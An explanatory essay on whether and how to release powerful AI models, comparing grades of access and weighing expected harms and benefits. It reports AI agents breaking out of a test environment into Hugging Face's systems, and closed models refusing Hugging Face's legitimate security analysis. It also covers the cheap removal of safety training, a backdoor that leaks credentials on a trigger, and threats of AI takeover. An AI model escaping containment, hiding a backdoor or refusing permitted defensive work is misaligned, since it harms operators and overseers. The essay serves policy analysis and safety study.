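# Deciding whether to release powerful AI models under uncertainty

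## What is decided when an AI model is released?

A company that has trained a powerful AI model must decide who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access through its servers, give selected customers early access, or publish the model for anyone to download. Unlike most product launches, publishing a model for download is irreversible. The company also has to choose before it knows how people will use or misuse the model. Much of decision theory applies here, because it studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know.

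### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A trained AI model is a list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model produces useful output, so they hold what the model has learned. Models can have billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to The Wire China. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the training data and code often stay private. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a survey by the non-profit Mozilla of 16 notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

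Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can see both. The developer can refuse a request, limit how many a user makes, close an account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, CBS News reported.

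Someone who downloads a model runs it on hardware of their choosing, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The hardware can be an obstacle. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla lists for serving it uses 64 or more specialised chips, though smaller open models run on a single one. Running a model themselves frees users from the developer's rules, which can be useful for legitimate work. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself.

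The same freedom lets a user remove the developer's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this result and several like it. It also cites a team that removed protections from a closed, hosted model through the service its developer offered for customising it, though a developer can shut such a service down.

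Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in practice, whatever the law may say about using the copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can roll back all the existing copies or ensure that all of them receive safety updates. A developer can delete its own file, ask websites to remove theirs and change the licence for later downloads, but the copies on private disks will still work. Developers of closed models, by contrast, can at least in theory reduce, restrict or block access, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out.

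Hosting a model also has permanent effects. An attack carried out through a hosted model can't be undone, thieves may copy the weights, and rivals may train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Still, a developer that hosts a model this year can publish its weights next year, whereas it can't withdraw weights it has already published. Some users value that permanence because no supplier can later withdraw or alter a model they have built a business on.

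### The dispute of July 2026

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration began to consider action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research. Against this background, the signatories of an open letter of July 24 argue that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers control. They grant that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The launch copy, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia,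 IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 as of August 3, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, which were not on the launch copy. Axios reports that Google and OpenAI joined the weekend after the launch.

Anthropic is on neither list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for at least some uses, competition. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory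 safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander called this statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander has a point, because mandatory testing achieves little unless a bad result changes or stops a release, and Amodei did not say what should happen after a bad result.

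Both camps are arguing at a time when open models are close behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the capability gap had narrowed since January 2025. The narrowing is less clear when the gap is measured in time. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the best open model 93 days behind on December 3. A lag of a few months limits what any single developer can prevent by withholding its model.

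### The parts of the decision

Decision theorists break any choice into five parts: options, states of the world, outcomes, values and probabilities. The options are the things the chooser can do, which here range from keeping the model private to publishing its weights. The states of the world are facts that affect the result but that the chooser neither controls nor fully knows. One such fact is whether the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus once someone has removed its safeguards. An option and a state together produce an outcome. Each outcome is given a number for how good or bad it is, called its value, and each state is given a probability.

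A state must be true or false regardless of which option the developer takes. "Some group has the money, the laboratory and the intent, and lacks only the expertise" meets this test. "An attacker gets hold of the model" depends on what the developer does, so it belongs among the outcomes. If the group that lacks only expertise could get the same help from a model already in circulation, its attack would happen under every option, and the developer should not attribute it to the release. The developer should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. The 2025 safety report found high-level consensus that evaluations of openness should use this measure.

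In an invented example with two options and two states, a developer either publishes its model's weights or keeps the model private. The model is "dangerous" if publication would lead to grave harm that would not otherwise happen, and "safe" if not.

| Option (invented example) | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | +20 | -100 |
| Keep the model private | 0 | 0 |

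The zeros are a baseline, and the other figures are gains and losses measured against it. The units are arbitrary, but it matters that a bad release destroys five times as much value as a good one creates. The -100 is a net figure, since many people would also find good uses for a dangerous model. If one option were better in both columns, the developer could choose it without asking how likely the model was to be dangerous. Here each option is better in only one column, so the developer needs a way to weigh the columns against each other, usually a probability. Where this example needs one, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 per cent.

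A developer that publishes a model without investigating the danger has made a bad decision, even if it is lucky and gets the table's +20.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech, a risk is any possible harm. Decision theorists often use the word more narrowly, for a choice in which the chooser knows the probabilities. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) gives the standard examples from psychology experiments: drawing balls from an urn or cards from a deck. Under uncertainty, in the narrow sense, the chooser can list the states but does not know their probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the states are, or what the outcomes are worth.

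Very little of a release decision involves risk in the narrow sense, where the probabilities are known. A developer can measure how often a model answers correctly or refuses by testing it repeatedly on a fixed set of questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI found before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 that the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. That test result is solid, but nobody knows how likely a model with such a score is to lead to an outbreak.

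Predicting harm from a model's score falls under uncertainty. The harm depends on how many of the people who download the model will try to hurt someone with it, and how many of those will succeed. These questions are clear enough, and there is some data on past attacks. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. But nearly all of that record comes from years when attackers had no capable AI model to help them, and a release would change that. Alexander expects early AI-assisted attacks to be small and to provoke governments into acting. He concedes that attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no attempts may occur between a slight improvement in attackers' abilities and a vast one.

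The uncertainty in the July dispute is deep because the letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about a mechanism, namely whether spreading a capability widely helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defence against it would take years even in the best case. The letter's view is stronger in software, where many teams with good models can find and repair flaws, and the Hugging Face case is a small piece of evidence for it. The answer may well differ between fields, and a single figure for "the chance that the model is dangerous" hides this.

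The list of states may also be incomplete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements made after a model is published can make it much more capable than it was in its developer's tests. A developer that publishes a model's weights is therefore also releasing the versions others will later make from them, which it cannot test in advance.

The decision also depends on values. Alexander thinks an AI can only be its user's property if its weights are open, and that if AI becomes central to life, open weights might decide whether people live as free citizens or as dependants of a few companies. Someone who shares that view will set the +20 in the invented example much higher than someone who thinks mainly of cheaper software. Amodei wants testing before release to settle the factual questions. It could settle some of them, but it can't show how much independence would justify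 a given number of cyberattacks. The 10 per cent in the example is also an assumption. A real developer has no such figure to look up, and decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without one.

### Whose decision it is

So far, developers have made this decision, one model at a time and with their own interests at stake. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model that needs them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. The rule is loose, since Google and OpenAI both signed the letter while offering mostly closed models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim.

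A regulator sets the terms on which many developers release models, including some developers that have yet to train one. It can require tests, ban certain exports, or watch and wait. The American telecommunications agency NTIA chose to wait in 2024, when it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act. In the autumn of 2026, China's commerce ministry drafted a ban on exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. The draft rule appears to have been enough to change developers'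 choices, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. A regulator's timing matters too. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

Economists also use an imaginary decision-maker, the social planner, who counts everyone's gains and losses and can direct every developer. The planner's choice serves as a standard for judging real decisions. In the invented example, the +20 and the -100 are the planner's figures, and the developer's own would be different. The developer collects only part of the +20, because much of the benefit goes to people who download the model and pay nothing. It would also bear only part of the -100, because the victims of an attack may live in another country and their losses may exceed everything the company owns. If its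 share of the harm is smaller than its share of the gain, it will be more willing to publish than the planner would be. Conversely, a company that expects lawsuits and blame for any disaster, and little income from free downloads, may hold back a model that the planner would publish.

A national regulator is closer to the planner than a company is, but its powers and its voters are limited to one country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks spread between countries once the weights are released. Amodei similarly concluded that the mandatory testing he proposed would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's agreement. He thought some limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons might be possible, because China would benefit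 from it too.

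## What choices lie between fully closed and fully open?

A real developer has more options than the two in the invented example, publishing the weights or keeping the model private. It can give a few chosen companies access, sell access through its servers, let customers retrain the model there, or give copies of the weights to laboratories it trusts. These options differ in what outsiders can do with the model, how much of that use the developer can see, and how much access it can take back.

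### Seven grades of access

| Grade | What outsiders gain | What the developer can observe | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly, though the developer may share results | All use, since only its staff have access | Any staff member's access |
| Selected partners | Early use for a few organisations | Partners' requests and the answers | Any partner's access |
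| Hosted access | Use by anyone who accepts the developer's terms | Requests, answers and accounts | Access for one user or for all |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A version adapted to the customer's task | Also the examples customers submit for training | Also the adapted versions |
| Weights for vetted holders | Private use and modification for approved organisations | What the holders report | Future deliveries, and existing copies only if the holders cooperate |
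| Safeguarded open weights | Private use and modification for anyone with the hardware | What users choose to publish | Nothing about existing copies |
| Weights with data and code | Also the means to check and repeat the training | What users choose to publish | Nothing about existing copies |

A developer that keeps a model internal can still share what the model produces. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recounts that DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about coronavirus proteins before it offered them any way to use the model. Internal use also carries risks. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), OpenAI investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that the main driver was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The invented example therefore simplifies when it assigns zeros to keeping the model private.

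Access for selected partners is usually hosted access limited to a few approved users. Anthropic chose this approach for its Mythos model, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because of cybersecurity concerns.

A developer that offers wider hosted access needs rules for users it doesn't know. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI generally considered some uses safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive uses case by case. Users of a hosted model depend on the provider's prices and conditions and may have to share confidential material with the provider. The provider may also refuse legitimate work, as Hugging Face found.

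Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. Shevlane proposed that developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The developer would vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds and keep the altered weights on its own servers. Vetting can fail, as it did when a team used a developer's own fine-tuning service to remove the protections from its hosted model, but the developer can at least delete the altered version.

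Giving weights only to vetted holders helps organisations that can't rely on someone else's servers. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies in which hosted models refuse to help. The weights can still leak, however. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) calls download restrictions unreliable because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor every holder, though she grants that the restrictions still pose an obstacle. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later.

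The risk of a leak grows with the number of people or organisations that hold a model's weights. Suppose that each of 50 holders has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights within a year (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. A single leak is enough to make the weights public, at a time the developer did not choose.

Developers that publish weights openly can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Commey assumes that these safeguards deter casual misuse but that sophisticated attackers can remove them. Testing can show how well the safeguards hold in practice. If the developer also publishes the training data and code, outsiders can study what the model learned from. They can also repeat the training with changes and, as Shevlane notes, could stop penalising unsafe behaviour.

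### What the main frameworks measure

The best-known ordering is Solaiman's gradient of release, which she based on generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. According to Solaiman, more open releases make outside audits and research easier but make risk harder to control. The levels mainly describe how people access the model. She treats who gets access as a separate choice, and a developer can open either a hosted or a downloadable model to everyone or only to approved users. She also divides what a developer can release into the model itself, materials for analysing its risks, and materials for replicating it. She concedes that the gradient leaves out some details of a release.

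Staged release is hard to place on this scale because it moves a model through the other levels over time. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and Solaiman notes that a model first released in stages may now count as downloadable.

Shevlane instead asks how much control the developer keeps over use. A file of weights is information that people can copy and inspect, but on the right computer it is also a tool. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by changing the model or making their own version.

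Shevlane thinks withholding part of the information is a poor substitute, because the same information serves good and bad uses. For example, when Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, they left out the last piece of code needed to make it write. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found replacement code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Staged release sits next to "fully closed" on Solaiman's gradient, but Shevlane denies that GPT-2, its most famous example, was a case of structured access, since anyone who downloaded one of the smaller versions could modify it freely.

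One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He adds that publishing the weights would not spread that power, because people who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like but no say in how others use it. This is a good answer for someone who wants collective rules, but it is less helpful to a business that wants the weights so that it doesn't depend on a supplier who might cut it off.

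White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, measure something else again, which is how fully outsiders can study and reproduce a model. They separate completeness, meaning how many of 17 listed components the developer releases, from openness, meaning whether each component has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Completeness has three classes:

- Class III requires the model's architecture, its final weights and basic documentation, including test results.
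- Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model.
- Class I adds the training data and the weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

Licensing is pass or fail in this framework, so a restrictive licence on the weights disqualifies a release from every class, however much else the developer has published. The classification does not depend on how dangerous a model is, so one that could help someone build a weapon might still reach Class I.

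More recent work looks beyond what the developer makes available. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which determines whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on the resources and qualities people need to use it. The paper divides access into resourcing, usability and utility. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) turn the ordering of release options into a rule that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to open a model, which is reasonable for a step nobody can reverse, but the rule gives no guidance on how much benefit a developer should give up while the evidence is missing.

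### Can releases be ranked from closed to open?

People use "openness" for at least four properties of a release: who can use the model (access), what outsiders can learn about how the developer made it (transparency), what users may legally do with it (licence terms), and what they can change in practice (modifiability). A release is often more open in some of these ways than in others, so a single scale doesn't describe it well.

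A developer can make a hosted model more transparent without giving up the weights. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Conversely, someone can have all the weights and still know little about the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented chip. When a certain trigger appeared, the model handed over the user's project credentials. The researchers thought that almost none of the security tools companies now run would detect this.

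Users can also do things with an open model that its licence forbids. Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military users allegedly adopted Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited military use. A licence can deter a law-abiding company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, much more easily than it can deter a criminal.

One release is more open than another if it is more open on at least one dimension and less open on none. If each is more open on some dimension, ranking them requires a judgement about which dimensions matter more. Sources disagree, for example, about BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers and researchers built in public. Solaiman classes it as fully open, along with GPT-J, a model from the research collective EleutherAI. White and colleagues accept GPT-J as open but not BLOOM, because BLOOM's licence restricts how people may use it.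 Compared with a model that has a permissive licence but secret training data, BLOOM is more transparent but has a more restrictive licence. Some game-theoretic models reduce openness to a number between 0 and 1, which assumes that someone has already decided how much each dimension matters.

A developer can move between internal use, hosted access and hosted fine-tuning in either direction, but after publishing the weights it can move only towards more openness. A smooth scale from closed to open also hides this difference, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* marks a break in the spectrum where the weights are published.

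Delivering weights to vetted holders comes close to an irreversible release, though it may not be one. Encryption could help the developer keep control. Shevlane describes methods that make a model perform well only with a secret key, which the developer can store on trusted hardware. He also describes software licences that expire. But he calls control over software on a user's own computer an uphill struggle, and a developer would be unwise to count such a delivery as reversible.

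The break concerns what the developer can undo, and is a poor guide to how much harm will follow, because publishing a weak model is as irreversible as publishing a dangerous one. Microsoft and Nvidia similarly say, in joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, as well as on whether the weights are open. With open weights, however, the organisation running the model may have to supply safeguards that a hosting developer would otherwise provide.

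### Kimi K3: downloadable and usable

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on July 16, 2026, then published the weights on July 27. During those eleven days it could still have decided to withhold them, although it had publicly promised to release them by July 27. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said it was working with hosting companies and open-source programmers to ensure a reliable rollout, which is a different purpose from holding back the weights to see how people misuse the model.

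Anyone could then download K3, but few could run it well. The model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each piece of text it processes, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. This reduces the amount of calculation, but the computers running the model must still store all the weights. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more specialised chips to run the model efficiently. Although this is not a strict minimum, it is far more than a small hospital or a lone researcher owns. Commey therefore treats the date the weights appear and the date a particular group can use them as separate facts. The gap between these dates affects attackers as well as defenders.

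On the day the weights appeared, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most charged the same as Moonshot, which was $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $15 per million returned. For ordinary customers, then, publication mainly meant a choice of hosts. The change was greater for Moonshot, because a user it bans can now go to another host, and a well-funded user whom every host refuses can rent chips to run the model. Cheaper hardware or smaller versions of the model may later let many more people run it without any further decision by Moonshot.

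The K3 licence requires a company that sells hosted access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). On Solaiman's gradient, K3 is downloadable, one level short of fully open. Under White and colleagues' rule, its licence would keep it out of even their lowest class. For someone worried about misuse, it matters most that the weights are public.

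### The cost of considering only two options

A decision-maker who considers only "open" and "closed" may miss the best choice. In a worked example, Commey compares four policies by their total effect on society, counting benefits, misuse, help to defenders and the harm from being unable to recall a model. The scores are in arbitrary units, and all are negative because the harms in his baseline outweigh the benefits, so the best policy is the one closest to zero.

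| Policy in Commey's baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Controlled access (hosted or restricted) | -1.459 |
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | -1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | -1.112 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | -1.955 |

If the first and last rows were the only options, the decision-maker would choose controlled access and end up 0.392 units below the best policy. Choosing wrongly between those two rows would lose 0.496 units. Leaving out the middle options therefore loses almost as much in this case as choosing wrongly between the ends.

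The middle options do well because each extreme has a large drawback that a partial measure can reduce. Controlled access reaches few defenders and brings few wider benefits, while minimally restricted weights reach everyone, including casual wrongdoers. Commey assumes that default safeguards prevent 62 per cent of casual misuse and make the model 13 per cent less useful for defence, which is a worthwhile trade-off if those figures are right. The defender-first window scores slightly better still because it delays the harms of publication while selected defenders prepare.

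These numbers are Commey's illustrative assumptions. He also ran the comparison on 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, and one of the two middle policies came first in about 75 per cent of them. When he widened the range of assumptions, their share fell to about 57 per cent, and controlled access alone came first in 32 per cent. He warns against reading such shares as probabilities. Controlled access was most often the best policy where casual misuse was severe, so a developer with strong evidence of that danger could rightly reject both middle options after considering them.

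Regulators face a related problem when they define "open" in a rule. If a law gave open models lighter duties and defined openness by licence, Kimi K3 could fail to qualify because of its terms for large hosting companies, while an equally capable model with a permissive licence would qualify. The difference in licences would matter to those companies, but it would do almost nothing to stop an attacker who had downloaded either model.

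## How are the expected gains and losses of a release calculated?

The usual way to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss is to calculate an expected value. For each option, the chooser multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In the invented example, with its 10 per cent chance of danger, publishing the weights has an expected value of 8:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 18 − 10 = 8

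Keeping the model private is worth 0 either way, so a developer that goes by expected value publishes.

The expected value of 8 is a long-run average, since a single release brings either +20 or -100. A hundred independent releases of this kind would bring roughly 90 gains of 20 and 10 losses of 100, for a net gain of about 800, or 8 per release. A society that makes many risky choices does well over time by taking those with a positive expected value, as long as no single loss is too large to recover from.

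The same calculation gives the chance of danger at which publishing stops being worthwhile. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing is worth 20(1 − p) − 100p, or 20 − 120p. This reaches zero when p is 20/120, or one in six. The developer should publish if p is below this break-even chance and keep the model private if p is above it. Advisers who put the danger at 5 and 15 per cent would therefore both recommend publishing, but one who put it at 18 per cent would recommend keeping the model private.

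The break-even chance depends on the values assigned to safe and bad releases. If a bad release counted as a loss of 200 instead of 100, the break-even chance would fall to 20/220, or about 9 per cent, and publishing at a 10 per cent chance of danger would have an expected value of -2. Someone who cares a great deal about independence from AI companies might value a safe release at 50 instead of 20, which would raise the break-even chance to one in three if the loss stayed at 100.

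A positive expected value is also not enough to justify publishing if a third option has a higher one. Suppose that hosted access would be worth +12 if the model is safe and −10 if it is dangerous (also invented figures). Its expected value is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 8 for publishing. Publishing is better than hosted access only if the chance of danger is below about 8 per cent.

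### Counting only what a release adds

The loss of 100 includes only the marginal risk, which is the harm that releasing the model would add. An analyst who used the total harm instead could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose that criminals using a dangerous model would cause losses of 250, but would cause 150 of that without it, using search engines, older software and models already available. With the total, the expected value of releasing the model is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 250 = −7. With the marginal loss, it is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, as before.

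Benefits, like risks, should be counted only if they are marginal. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies or smaller models, and beyond what already published models bring. If existing open models already supply 15 of the 20 units of benefit in the example, a safe release adds only 5, and the expected value of publishing falls to -5.5.

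In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess the marginal risk of one kind of misuse. The analyst first names the misuse and the people likely to attempt it, then describes how much of it already happens and what defences exist. Next, the analyst presents evidence of what open models add, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, email filters catch many fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes such messages well adds less harm than one would expect from its skill alone.

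The paper works through two cases with different results. The first is the use of open models to find weaknesses in software. Attackers have long had automated tools for this, and defenders use similar tools to find and repair the weaknesses first. The paper found no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and it rates the marginal risk as low. The second case is sexual images of real people made without their consent, for which the paper rates the marginal risk as considerable. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But people can train open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shares such a model, non-experts can use it easily. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and the paper found few plausible defences.

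The low rating for software weaknesses dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the analysis should be repeated before anyone applies the rating to a new model.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that these studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that the harm estimate should cover what a well-resourced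 group could produce by training the model further, because ordinary users can run any altered version the group publishes.

A marginal risk assessment covers only part of this calculation. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework for assessing marginal risk provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, ignores the losses from not releasing a model, and does not cover risks that nobody has thought of yet.

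### An estimate for models that could help make biological weapons

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attempted the whole calculation for one kind of model in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, saying it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that biological weapons were its main concern. Greenblatt estimated that if models with that ability had open weights, they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published such models and hosted ones had good safeguards. He stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

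The figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an average over possible years. In nearly all of them, no AI-assisted pandemic would happen, but in a few, one would kill millions. Greenblatt put COVID-19's death toll at around 30 million and thought open models at this level would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year.

These inputs give 30,000 expected deaths (0.1 per cent of 30 million), not Greenblatt's headline figure of 100,000. To reach 100,000, either the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent a year or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. A smaller increase in both could also be enough, and Greenblatt notes that some pandemics could be far deadlier and that a well-publicised attack could inspire others. But he does not show such a combination, so his headline figure may be about three times too high on his own inputs.

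To compare the deaths with economic benefits, Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range that allows for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At that value, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, and 30,000 would cost $30 billion to $300 billion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth $100 billion or more, because they would have to raise GDP by around 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with releasing the same model without its weights. If nothing else counted, he would consider publishing the weights harmful.

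He reaches a different verdict because he also counts how a release affects a larger danger, that future AI systems far more capable than today's could escape human control. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain a model freely, study it without its safeguards and examine its inner workings. He also expects capable open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could help society prepare. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

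This conclusion depends heavily on how large Greenblatt thinks the later danger is. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. In a world of eight billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open weights reduced this toll by one part in 16,000, it would prevent 100,000 deaths, as many as it caused. Greenblatt does not make this calculation, but it shows how little open weights would need to help. The result is also fragile, because nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure that it is a reduction. Open models may also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad.

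Even so, Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases. The deaths would be a serious and fairly direct harm, the benefit is uncertain, and he thinks campaigners could achieve more by working on other things. He would consider publication an aggressive step for a company to take alone, unless an impartial and legitimate body such as a citizens' assembly had decided on it. But he also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against releases at this level, because they would be starting a politically damaging fight over something that probably helps their cause. He still wants them to hold companies to their published safety commitments.

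His verdict reverses for more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once models can survive and copy themselves without human help, or can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. He expects the same, with less confidence, once models can significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons. Release could be harmful earlier if the weights revealed important technical advances to rival developers. The benefits of release would shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

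*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also calls for cost-benefit analysis, but opposes release at a lower level of risk. It says it is irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and proposes an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. It accepts that open weights can advance safety research. Greenblatt, however, gives this research enough weight to offset a large number of expected deaths. He acknowledges that someone who expects governments and companies to handle later AI systems competently has little reason to give it that much weight.

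Both the expected gains and losses would change if developers and governments took precautions. Greenblatt estimates that removing hazardous virology material from the training data might cut the risk from an open model to a half or a third of its original level, although a determined group could later train the model on that material. He thinks much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. A developer should therefore calculate the value of releasing a model with these precautions as a separate option.

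### Objections from readers

Several commenters on Greenblatt's post disputed his estimate. One argued that he overrated the research benefit, because safety researchers had barely used the weights of the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller models. The commenter added that small models would become dangerous later and that developers could remove hazardous material from them more cheaply. If so, a developer could publish small models, hold back the largest, and keep most of the benefit. Someone conceded in reply that further open models might hardly matter for research, but predicted that researchers would increasingly use somewhat bigger ones. The objection about research is more damaging than a dispute about the exact number of deaths, because research is one of the two main benefits that Greenblatt weighs against those deaths.

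Another commenter doubted that terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, since many cheap and destructive attacks are already open to them but rarely happen. Greenblatt agreed that potential attackers are few and that this greatly reduces the risk, but his estimate requires only a small chance that a few slightly competent people try. Another reader thought 0.1 per cent was too low and asked how Greenblatt had arrived at it. He does not derive the number in the post, though he says in a footnote that he understands it to be similar to relevant experts' estimates.

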